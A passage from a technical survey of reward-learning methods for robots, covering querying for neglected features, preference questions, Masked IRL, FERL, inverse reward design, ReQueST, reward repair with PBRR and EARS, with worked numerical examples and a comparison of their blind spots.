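| Tilt of cup (degrees) | 3, 4, 2, 4, 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 41 to 1 for attended |
| Height above table (cm) | 10, 16, 22, 13, 19 | 22.5 | 20 | 80 | 3 to 1 for attended |
| Distance to laptop (cm) | 10, 40, 20, 50, 30 | 250 | 60 | 240 | 32 to 1 for neglected |

The odds assume chi-squared distributions scaled to these averages. Height varies over 20 times as much as tilt in raw numbers, but it still looks more like a feature the person attended to. If every set is equally likely beforehand, the probability is 71 per cent for "laptop only" and 24 per cent for "laptop and height". ASQ keeps only the most probable set, so it would ask about the laptop and ignore a one-in-four chance that height needs attention too.

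Merker and colleagues note that the number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. But if the prior also treats the features independently, the product form makes it possible to find the best set by judging each feature separately, as in the table, without comparing every set. Independence is an approximation, and the researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated. For example, a person who swings wide of the laptop may have to pass closer to somebody sitting at the table.

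Irrelevant features also vary widely, since nobody controls them. ASQ removes them first by asking a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) about one feature at a time. The prompt instructs the model to answer 1 only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 in unclear cases. This spares the person questions about forks and apples. It also means ASQ never asks about the heirloom bowl from the earlier example, even when distance to the bowl is in the feature set, because most people wouldn't mind where the cup passes it.

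A wide spread can have other causes. Suppose the person wants the cup at least 40 centimetres from the laptop and doesn't care beyond that. Distances of 45, 90 and 60 centimetres all satisfy them, but the variance is large. A feature that measures only the shortfall below 40 would be 0 for all three, so the result of the test depends on how the feature is coded. An unrecorded quantity, such as the liquid level in the earlier example of the full and nearly empty cups, can also make carefully chosen distances look arbitrary.

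A small variance can also mislead. If the laptop sits in a far corner, every path keeps about the same distance from it. Reference distributions simulated in that scene would both be narrow and overlap, so the test would at least be inconclusive. References from more varied scenes would make it look as if the demonstrator had paid close attention to the feature. Poor coverage is one of the two reasons the researchers give for weak demonstrations, and the variance test is much less suited to detecting it than to detecting divided attention.

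### A request for new demonstrations

Once ASQ has chosen a set, the robot names the features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". The person then gives a few more demonstrations with those features in mind.

The refit treats the old and new demonstrations differently. For the old ones, β is low on the neglected features and high on the others. For the new ones it is the other way round. The weights θ are the same for both sets. Working out the slope of the combined log-likelihood for one weight gives

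slope for θᵢ = sum over both sets of: (share of demonstrations) × βᵢ × (mean count − expected count)

Each set has its own βᵢ and expected count, so a low β nearly removes a set's influence on that weight. The old demonstrations no longer push the laptop weight towards zero, and the new ones barely change the weight on keeping the cup upright.

The second, less obvious effect is that people who concentrate on the laptop are likely to get careless about everything else. Fitting the reward to all the demonstrations equally could then make people seem indifferent to spills, which would repeat the original mistake with a different feature.

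Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee, with four features that mattered: laptop, person, height above the table and uprightness. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five targeted ones. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards. Two comparison methods queried randomly chosen features, and another, the oracle, was always given the neglected ones.

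When one feature was neglected, ASQ beat the random methods regardless of which feature it was, and came close to the oracle. When two were neglected, it still beat them, by an amount that depended on the pair. It also did at least as well as random choice after the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors. However, a weakly demonstrated feature is not always worth asking about. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low.

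These simulations make ASQ's task easier in one way, because the demonstrator follows the same model of attention that produced the reference distributions, with β either high or zero for a whole session. As the researchers point out, real attention can drift in the middle of a movement. The simulations also make the task harder in one way, because the simulated person ignores everything except the named feature when giving new demonstrations, while a real person may only care a bit less about the rest.

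### What twelve people did when the robot explained itself

The study with people used a real Franka arm. Twelve participants moved a mug to the edge of a table under three conditions, which everyone went through in varying order:

- **Unguided:** the robot asked for a demonstration and gave no context.
- **Rollout:** the robot first moved the way its current reward favoured, then asked.
- **Explanation:** the request named the feature in question.

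The neglected feature was distance to the person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task. They heard all four objectives beforehand, so nobody was indifferent to either feature. For each participant, the researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the normalised reward changed.

It rose by 0.021 on average with explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. The difference between explanations and the other two conditions was statistically significant, though the gain was only about 2 per cent of the full scale. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the request and the refit without using the variance test.

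Most of the measured benefit came from knowing how to weight the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the researchers used the separately weighted refit only in the explanation condition, because they could assume only there that participants had attended to the named feature. With an ordinary refit, the demonstrations from that condition lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weighted refit to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The explanation justifies those weights, but the study doesn't establish that it makes the demonstrations themselves more informative.

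With explanations, differences between participants grew on the features that the robot had not named, by up to 3.4 times for laptop distance in the task about the person. This fits the idea that people attended less to those features. The average distance to the named object hardly changed. In the laptop task, it was 0.380 with explanations and 0.378 without guidance.

Participants also came to differ more on the named feature itself. Some thought they were being asked to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The phrase "distance to the laptop" names a feature but doesn't specify what to demonstrate about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour. They also suggest asking whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting any demonstrations, so that a person who is truly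 indifferent could answer in one word.

In the rollout condition, participants saw the path that the robot preferred and knew all four objectives, but they still often picked the wrong feature to correct. This is also relevant to contrastive queries, because people can apparently have trouble with the same comparison that ALGAE gives to a language model. Several participants still liked the rollout because it gave them a specific path to fix. Five participants preferred it, five preferred explanations and two preferred no guidance. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

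### Asking for a choice instead

ASQ requires the person to give new demonstrations of a task that was too demanding the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 successor, Merker and colleagues replace these demonstrations with *preference questions*, in which the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one. The method keeps ASQ's diagnosis, which sorts the features into well demonstrated, weakly demonstrated and irrelevant.

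A robot that learns this way keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer. The standard approach starts from the distribution that the demonstrations imply. That starting point, the *prior*, is misleading for a neglected feature, because it already leans towards indifference. The new method approximates the distribution by a Gaussian and edits it for each group:

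- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps the fitted means and uncertainties.
- For weakly demonstrated features, it makes the prior flat, so that only the answers determine these weights. (The whole weight vector has length at most 1, which keeps the range finite.)
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior around zero. A language model votes ten times on each feature, and the more votes for "irrelevant", the tighter the concentration.

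The robot then picks the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) had already argued for this criterion because it tends to produce questions that people can answer. The chance that the person picks trajectory A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = β₁θ₁(φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)) + β₂θ₂(φ₂(A) − φ₂(B)) + …

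A hypothetical example shows why the flat prior matters. Suppose the weight on laptop distance is either 0 or 0.6, and two trajectories differ only in that distance, by 5 units. With β = 1, a person who cares about the distance picks the more distant path 95 per cent of the time, and an indifferent person picks it half the time. If both weights are equally probable, the person's answer gives about 0.21 of the one bit needed to settle which is correct. If careless demonstrations have led the robot to put a 95 per cent probability on the zero weight, the same question gives only 0.03 bits, so the robot is likely to ask about something else. Even if it does ask, the person must choose the more distant path five times in a row before the larger weight becomes the more probable one.

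Each question can also include an explanation of which features are neglected and a request to focus on them. The update then sets β to 0 for all other features, on the assumption that they did not influence the choice.

### Fewer questions, with a limit on explanations

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a second scene, in which an arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. There are 10 ways to neglect one or two of the four relevant features, so the two scenes give 20 configurations.

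Averaged over all configurations, the edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The paper's headline figure of 30.8 per cent is the largest gap in any configuration, reached after four questions in the stove scene when the demonstrations had neglected both distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only suppressed the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the edited prior, so much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features.

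A wrong diagnosis discards good information. If the variance test marks a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, its weight has to be learned again from scratch. The learned reward then starts out worse than necessary and stays worse until enough questions have been answered.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations improved the learned reward over the first few questions and then made it worse. Answers based only on the laptop show that the person wants distance from it, but not how much tilt they would accept in exchange. As the weight on the laptop feature grew, the other weights had to shrink because the length of the weight vector was limited. The researchers suggest widening the explanation once a feature is mostly resolved, but they have not tested when to do it.

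In the user study, twelve people answered ten questions per task about animated trajectories, with either the standard or the edited prior and with or without an explanation. Participants gave no demonstrations. The robot's starting belief came from a simulated demonstrator who had ignored either the laptop or the person. The method received the correct sorting of features, so the study, like the ASQ study, did not test whether the diagnosis was accurate.

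After ten questions, the edited prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount when used alone. Together they improved it more than their separate effects would predict. These results seem more favourable to explanations than the simulation results, although each task had only one neglected feature. This is probably because real people watching two animations, unlike simulated people, don't weigh all the features correctly without help.

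Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload rating from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Still, participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly. One participant was unsure how much priority the named feature should have over the others, a weakness that also appeared in the simulations.

The researchers also compared their workload ratings with those of the ASQ participants. Physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was also lower for answering questions (17.4 versus 24.2), but the difference was not significant with twelve people in each group. Choosing between animations is clearly less physically demanding, but there is no good evidence yet that it takes less thought.

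### Masked IRL: using language to mark what matters

Both of these methods need more input from the person after the demonstrations. Masked IRL (Hwang and colleagues, November 2025) instead uses an instruction that accompanies each demonstration. For example, "Stay away from the laptop" shows that the laptop matters even if the recorded distances from it vary. Because the method works on the raw state, it has to use the language to identify which of the recorded numbers are relevant.

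Of the 19 numbers in their state, three give the position of the robot's hand, nine its rotation, three each the positions of the person and the laptop, and one the height of the table. For each instruction, GPT-4o produces a *mask* that marks every number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). A correct mask for the laptop instruction keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop, which leaves 13 numbers marked 0. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward r:

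total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × sum of |r(state with noise) − r(state)|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simpler alternative is to set irrelevant numbers to zero before the network receives them, but then a single error in the mask removes information for good. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still overrule the mask. In simulation, zeroing worked well with correct masks and poorly with GPT-4o's, while the penalty worked with both.

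People often leave out part of an instruction, as in "Stay away" or just "Table". Masked IRL then borrows ALGAE's comparison. GPT-5 receives the demonstration, the shortest path between the same two points and the vague instruction, and completes the instruction so that it explains the difference. The completed versions included the right one 76.4 per cent of the time, in a test with only three objects to choose from and one preference at a time. The masks compared with the correct ones as follows:

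| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

The last column fell slightly after the instructions were completed, from 0.910 to 0.882, although the paper's caption describes an improvement in every measure. The drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but it would matter if it were real, because the training penalty discourages the network from using any relevant number that the mask leaves out. The clearer gain is that the masks let through fewer irrelevant numbers.

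For the tests on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The robot chose among recorded test trajectories for preferences it had not trained on. *Regret*, the true reward lost by not choosing the best trajectory, was 44.8 per cent lower with GPT-4o's masks than for a network that received the instruction but no mask. With correct masks, it was 59.4 per cent lower, so mask errors removed a noticeable part of the benefit. Hwang and colleagues report that the network without masks often failed to do both when instructed to stay close to the table and away from the person's face.

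A mask can only narrow down the explanations for a demonstration. If the instruction is just "Laptop" and the demonstrations pass the laptop at every distance, marking it as relevant gives the network no evidence about whether to stay near it or keep away. Masked IRL therefore works best when the demonstrations are consistent but fit too many explanations. ASQ and its successor collect new evidence about the neglected feature, so they are the better choice when the demonstrations are careless.

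### A quantity outside the list

All three methods start from a list of features supplied in advance. ASQ can compute a variance only for features on that list, the preference questions adjust the weights of those same features, and Masked IRL chooses among 19 recorded numbers. If the mug must also stay away from a plant whose position is not among the 19, no mask can select that position.

The quality of the feature list limits the learned reward, even when the list includes the right object. Merker and colleagues ran their learned rewards on an arm that carried a knife past a stove and a cat. The stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still score as fairly far away. Asking more questions would have refined the weight on that distance, but the reward would still not have accounted for the edge.

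A missing feature can also look like a poorly demonstrated one. Suppose the person steers around a bowl that is not in the feature set and is in a different place each time. The distance to the laptop varies widely as a result, so ASQ selects the laptop for its next query. The person gives careful demonstrations around the laptop, and the robot learns a weight for it with high certainty, but the bowl is still missing from the reward. An engineer who sees a high variance should first check whether the current features can explain the individual detours, and use a contrastive query if they can't.

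## Other ways to find gaps in a reward, and when to choose them

A contrastive query needs good demonstrations and a preference that a language model is likely to suggest. If either is missing, an engineer can instead use methods that rely on movements in which a person shows the feature itself, an existing reward, or a person's judgement of behaviour that no robot has carried out yet. Some of these methods produce a new feature, while others change the reward so that the robot behaves better without identifying what was missing.

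### Showing the feature by hand

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced the feature traces described earlier, in which a person guides the robot's arm from where a feature is strong to where it is weak. In their method, FERL, the robot asks for traces when a person pushes the arm off its path and the estimated rationality β for that push is too low.

A neural network then learns the feature by comparing states within each trace. These comparisons alone wouldn't make the feature's values consistent across traces, so FERL also treats the feature as having the same value at the start of every trace, and likewise at the end of every trace. The traces in the arm experiments averaged 39 states. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them, which is why a few minutes of guiding an arm can provide enough data to train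 a network.

FERL then sets the new feature's weight using the earlier push, which the old features could not explain. The person therefore conveys what the feature is separately from how much it matters, whereas a demonstration has to convey both at once.

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a seven-jointed arm in three tasks, each with one feature removed from the reward: distance from the laptop, height above the table, or a personal-space feature that asks for more room in front of a person than beside them. They compared it with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which received the known features, the raw state and up to ten expert demonstrations averaging 61 states. They measured each learned reward's error at 10,000 random arm positions, most of them far from the training data. FERL's error was lower in all three tasks with any amount of data, and it fell as the number of traces grew,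 while the comparison method's error showed no such trend.

Twelve people then taught the same three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method used expert demonstrations from the physical arm. This is good evidence that people can give useful traces, but experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers had told participants which feature to teach. In real use, a person who dislikes what the robot is doing has to work out why before giving a trace.

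When the network took both positions and rotations as input, it learned accidental correlations, so Bobu and colleagues trained it on only positions or only rotations, depending on the feature. This required someone to know which kind of measurement mattered. The researchers also expect trouble with abstract features such as comfort, which people may not know how to show, and with features that change abruptly, such as a boundary the arm must not cross.

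In the 2022 extension, Bobu and colleagues had people teach every feature from scratch before demonstrating the task. This approach beat deep inverse reinforcement learning most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Engineers write many rewards by hand, without using demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the scenes the designer had in mind, and should not rely on it elsewhere.

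Their example is a robot that has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer writes a reward and tests it on maps with grass and dirt, where it works. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered.

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training scene. If w̃ is the written weights and w the true ones, then

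P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature counts of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training scene, and β is the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each one. In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the designer as having given β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃ and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. β is larger for a more reliable designer, who therefore counts as having given more demonstrations.

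The training maps contain no lava, so every behaviour there has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both exp(β · w·φ̃) and Z̃(w), so it drops out. The written reward therefore leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged, and a written weight of zero is no evidence that lava is harmless.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step scores −1. A direct path takes 10 steps, three of them on lava, and a detour takes 14 steps. If the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, the direct path scores −40, −10 or +20. The average is −10, which beats the detour's −14, so a planner that maximises the average would cross the lava. A planner that guards against the worst case would take the detour, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with risk-averse planning.

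The experiments used four versions of this world. In two, the reward had an indicator for lava. In the other two it had none, and each type of terrain produced its own pattern in a long list of raw measurements. The robot avoided lava even without the indicator, because the training maps provided no basis for relying on any reward for measurements of that kind. But it never identified lava as the problem. The same caution would keep it away from a new but harmless carpet, and an engineer who wants it to cross the carpet has to supply more information.

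Inverse reward design needs the written reward and an accurate record of the scenes in which the designer checked it, but no labels. It assumes that the reward works well in those scenes, so it can't help if the reward already fails there.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

A designer's final reward mostly shows which behaviour is best in the training scene, and little about how the designer would rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an assistant that books flights. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She begins with a reward based only on price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover. She adds a penalty for layovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. Later, with a different set of flights, it books a cheap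 overnight one because she never added a penalty for those.

In the active version, Alice chooses between two rewards that both ignore layovers and would both lead to bad behavior. One would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second reward, so she must mind the overnight flight more than the $2 difference.

Questions like this can provide much more information. If five candidate rewards lead to different behaviour and Alice never makes mistakes, naming the best one has five possible outcomes. Comparing them in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which has 120 possible outcomes. The method picks each question for the information it should provide and runs the inverse reward design calculation after every answer. Alice can also set one or two weights herself, with the others fixed at informative values.

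Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer in a flight task, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and in a navigation task with 20 objects. Each experiment allowed 20 questions. With randomly chosen questions, small sets of rewards overtook ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Larger sets gave more information on the first question, but they did not settle the comparisons between inferior options that matter in new scenes. (The simulated designer was as accurate with large sets as with small ones, which is unlikely for a real one.)

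In another of their tests, the true reward contained hundreds of terms that combined two features, but the simulated designer only answered questions about simple weighted sums. The method recovered the true reward well when its candidate rewards included these combined terms, but when they were limited to weighted sums, it assigned high confidence to a reward that did badly in new scenes. High certainty about the weights therefore does not show that the feature set is complete.

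The active version can reveal that a listed feature, or a combination of listed features, matters. But it can't learn a weight for lava from maps without lava, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest actively designing the training scenes as well.

### Labelling imagined behaviour before deployment

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, went beyond the training scenes. Their method, ReQueST, invents trajectories and asks a person to judge them before any agent acts on the learned reward:

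1. An agent moves at random, and a neural network learns from the recordings how the world responds to actions.
2. ReQueST uses this model to construct trajectories of four kinds: ones on which several copies of the reward model disagree, ones with a high predicted reward, ones with a low predicted reward, and ones unlike anything labelled so far.
3. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
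4. The reward model retrains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with what the model has learned.

In ReQueST, a trajectory with a high predicted reward serves the same purpose as the alternative in a contrastive query. But there is no demonstration to compare it with, so the person has to say directly whether the behaviour is good.

The clearest test takes place in a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent starts at the lower left, so it rarely comes near the trap. During testing it starts at the upper right and has to get around the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, whose queries covered only trajectories from the training environment, recognised none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time.

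Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that methods confined to the training environment would fail. They also compared ReQueST with a stronger baseline that drew random trajectories from ReQueST's own model of the world. ReQueST learned faster than this baseline in the square, but its final performance was clearly better only in a car-racing game. Much of the first result therefore came from being able to ask about any position, and a smaller part came from choosing the questions well.

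ReQueST also has to balance informative questions against realistic ones. In the square, it worked only when the invented trajectories could jump to places the agent could not have reached. In car racing, it did best when every trajectory obeyed the learned physics, because the two environments were similar and impossible images are hard to judge. Simulated users gave all the labels, so the experiments do not show how well people can judge strange trajectories. The agent may also enter unsafe states while exploring randomly in step 1, although the resulting model can be reused for many later tasks.

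Because the reward model takes the raw state as input, its reward can depend on a consideration that nobody listed. That consideration has no label in the model, so a person has to infer from examples what the model has learned.

### Repairing a reward that agents exploit

An engineer often has a written reward that is mostly right but has a loophole. Starting again from preferences would throw away the good part. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

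repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction, g, is a neural network that takes a state, an action and the next state. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the repaired reward and compares its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, which is any existing way of doing the task, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and PBRR refits g to all the preferences collected so far.

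More than one correction to a reward can fit the same preference. In the earlier scene with three routes, a reward based on length gives the straight path over the laptop −1.0 and the detour −1.3, but the person prefers the detour. PBRR could either raise the detour's reward or lower the straight path's reward by 1.3. Either change puts the detour ahead by 1 and gives the person's choice a predicted probability of 73 per cent, so an ordinary preference loss is the same for both.

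PBRR settles this with a loss that has three terms:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ_preferred)²]

- L_pref is the ordinary preference loss. It is small when the repaired reward ranks the pairs as the person did.
- The λ₁ term covers pairs that the *written* reward already ranked correctly. It keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories, so that the repair leaves the working parts of the reward alone.
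- The λ₂ term covers pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. It penalises any correction to the trajectory the person preferred.

With the two routes, raising the detour's reward by 1.3 adds 1.69λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the straight path's reward adds nothing. PBRR therefore lowers the reward of the bad behaviour. This suits cases where the reward is too high for some behaviour, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say most known examples of exploitation are of this kind. Lowering the reward also avoids giving extra reward to any poor actions by the reference policy, which the correction did with the ordinary loss. Both λ values shrink over the rounds, so enough preferences can override the assumption.

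The tests used four simulated tasks. In the first, a policy sets pandemic restrictions. The written reward omits the political damage lockdowns cause, which is a missing feature in the strict sense, so the trained policy keeps strict rules even when hardly anyone is infected. In the second, the written reward is the average speed of traffic, and automated cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that slower vehicles can't join. In the third, a policy gives insulin, and the written reward puts treatment costs ahead of health. In the fourth, a policy waters tomatoes in a small grid, where standing at a sprinkler makes every plant look watered.

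The main baseline learned a reward from scratch from preferences. After only two rounds, PBRR performed much better than this baseline and every other comparison method in three of the four tasks. In traffic control, PBRR and the main baseline performed equally well. By the end of the labelling budget, PBRR matched or beat every method in every task. Its performance was steadier too, while some other methods got worse as preferences accumulated. Each result averages three training runs, with preferences simulated from the true reward.

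PBRR did better than learning a reward from scratch partly because it started with the written reward. It also did better than a fairer baseline, which added a correction to the written reward too, but used the ordinary loss and chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed. Giving that baseline PBRR's loss closed the gap only in traffic control, so both the loss and the comparisons with a reference policy matter.

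Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once PBRR's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. They assume noiseless preferences based on regret (how much worse a trajectory's actions are than the best available ones). A policy that is optimal under the repaired reward has no regret under that reward. But if the person had preferred one of the reference policy's trajectories to the learned policy's, the repaired reward would have to assign the learned policy some regret, which is a contradiction. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, and it doesn't strictly cover the experiments, where the simulated preferences were noisy and based on total reward. PBRR's policies still beat the reference policy in all four tasks.

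The repaired reward can still have loopholes. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when trained for longer than it had been during PBRR's repair. The correction is also hard to inspect, and PBRR does not label what was missing. An engineer could try to split the correction into readable features, as *IR3* does for language models.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list later work on flawed written rewards, including methods that learn from corrective actions or people's explanations. A 2025 method is closer to inverse reward design and recalibrates a reward that already works nearly optimally. PBRR doesn't need corrective actions, explanations, or a reward that already works well.

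### Designing the features before anything runs

PBRR trains a new policy in every round, which may be slow or unsafe. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a two-stage method that needs no trajectories.

In the first, two language models hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They work from a description of the task and the list of recorded variables. They propose things that people might care about, drop those that the recorded variables can't measure, and write the rest as Python functions. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a trajectory.

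In the second stage, EARS makes up trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. Each question compares two of these trajectories, which differ in at most two features so that they are easier to judge. For example, one might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. EARS then uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature. ReQueST also asked about invented behaviour, but it had to generate every state. An imagined trajectory in EARS is only a short list of feature totals, which may be physically impossible to achieve.

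The score for EARS is the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards on 500 trajectories, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With 2,000 simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on two objectives in the insulin task. When it drew imagined values for the raw recorded variables instead of the designed features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07 because many of its questions were then about variables that did not matter.

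The true reward can't score imagined trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the preferences with a stand-in reward that could. This gave the preferences an unusual advantage, because the stand-in was fitted to the same 500 trajectories later used for the evaluation. A second experiment avoided this problem by having a language model answer EARS's questions after reading a specification of the kind a careful stakeholder might write. On the two insulin objectives, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89, while a language model that wrote the whole reward directly from the same specification scored 0.27 and 0.79. On one traffic objective, EARS scored close to 0 and the direct method scored 0.27. No human has yet answered EARS's questions in a published test.

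The pandemic task suggests that EARS does less well when a feature is easy to miss. The task's two objectives are identical except for one term, a political penalty for tightening the rules while less than 0.5 per cent of the population is infected, critically ill or dead. With simulated preferences, EARS scored 0.94 without this term and 0.73 with it. This is probably because the penalty depends on infections and a change in the rules together, which a weighted sum of separate features for the two cannot express.

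The questions in the second stage are unlikely to expose such an omission, because the person, or the language model standing in for one, sees only the totals of the designed features. Someone who cares how a lockdown affects schools can't take that into account if no feature measures it. A person who sees a real trajectory can notice something that the features leave out. EARS is therefore a way to write a good first feature set, but the set still needs to be checked against actual behaviour.

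The rank correlation doesn't provide that check, because a reward can rank trajectories well and still train a bad policy, as Tien and colleagues found. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the correlation partly because training policies in these tasks takes a lot of compute.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Starting material | Human input | Can it find a feature outside the set? | Can a person read the result? | Main blind spot |
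|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive query (ALGAE) | Demonstrations, a partial feature set, a description of the scene | None after the demonstrations, apart from deciding when to stop | Yes, if a language model thinks of it and code can compute it | Yes, as a named function | Unusual preferences |
| FERL | A partial feature set and a correction it can't explain | About ten traces per feature | Yes, if the person can identify and show it | Only by plotting its values | Abstract or abrupt features |
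| Inverse reward design | A written reward and the scenes it was made for | None after writing the reward | No, but the robot avoids unfamiliar measurements | Partly, as a range of possible weights | A reward that fails in its own training scenes |
| Active inverse reward design | Candidate rewards and a training scene | Choices between rewards | Only combinations of listed features | Yes, if the features are readable | Anything absent from the training scene |
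| ReQueST | Recordings of random behaviour and a few labelled demonstrations | A label for every step of each invented trajectory | Yes, without naming it | No | Situations its model can't generate |
| PBRR | A written reward and a reference policy | Preferences between whole trajectories | Yes, without naming it | The written part only | Concerns on which the two policies don't differ |
| EARS | A task description and a list of recorded variables | Preferences between lists of totals, or a written specification | Only while designing the set | Yes, as named functions with weights | Anything missing from the totals it shows |

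None of these methods can use a quantity that nobody recorded. The table omits Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which is for features already in the set.

The methods can't be ranked by their published scores, because each paper measures something different. ALGAE's normalised reward is 0 for the worst available trajectory, while PBRR's scale puts 0 at the reference policy, so a score of 0.7 would mean something different on each. FERL's tests measure errors in the reward across arm positions, and ReQueST's measure how often an agent reaches the goal or falls into the trap. PBRR and EARS share three tasks, but PBRR scores the behaviour of trained policies, while EARS scores rankings.

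Counts of human input are also hard to compare. One label in ReQueST covers a single step, one preference in PBRR's insulin task covers two trajectories of up to 5,760 steps each, and one trace in FERL gives hundreds of comparisons. Outside ALGAE and FERL, these experiments used simulated people, so we don't know how long real people would take or how many mistakes they would make. A fair test would remove the same feature from the same reward, give every method an hour of a person's time and then compare the robots' behaviour in new scenes.

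### Choosing a method in three cases

**Good demonstrations and no labelling budget.** Suppose an engineer has ten good demonstrations of an arm carrying coffee, spread over several table layouts, and the people who gave them have left. The engineer should first fit the known features and check whether they explain each demonstration. If they don't, a contrastive query is the natural choice because it can be made without the demonstrators. The engineer can hold back one layout to test each proposed feature.

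FERL, ReQueST and PBRR all need new input from a person. EARS can run on a written specification alone, but it would ignore the ten demonstrations, the best evidence available. It could still provide extra candidates if the features found by the contrastive query keep failing on the held-back layout. If the check shows that no feature is missing but the demonstrations don't determine the weight of a known feature, the engineer will have to ask someone to settle it. Until then, it makes sense to plan cautiously over the range of plausible weights, as in inverse reward design.

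In the motorway example, the automated cars exploit a hand-written reward for average speed by blocking the on-ramp. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blockade leaves two vehicles standing still while 28 travel at 30 metres per second, so the average speed is 28. When everyone can merge, all 30 vehicles travel at 25. The reward is therefore 3 higher when the on-ramp is blocked.

An engineer who can see what is wrong should add the missing feature. A penalty of more than 1.5 for each waiting vehicle makes merging the better choice and requires no labeling. PBRR is worth the labeling effort when the exploit is hard to describe, or when every fix by hand leads to a new exploit. People compare the blockade with ordinary driving, and the correction lowers the reward for whatever distinguishes the blockade. If the cars then learn to let vehicles on one at a time at walking pace, the next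 round of comparisons exposes that too.

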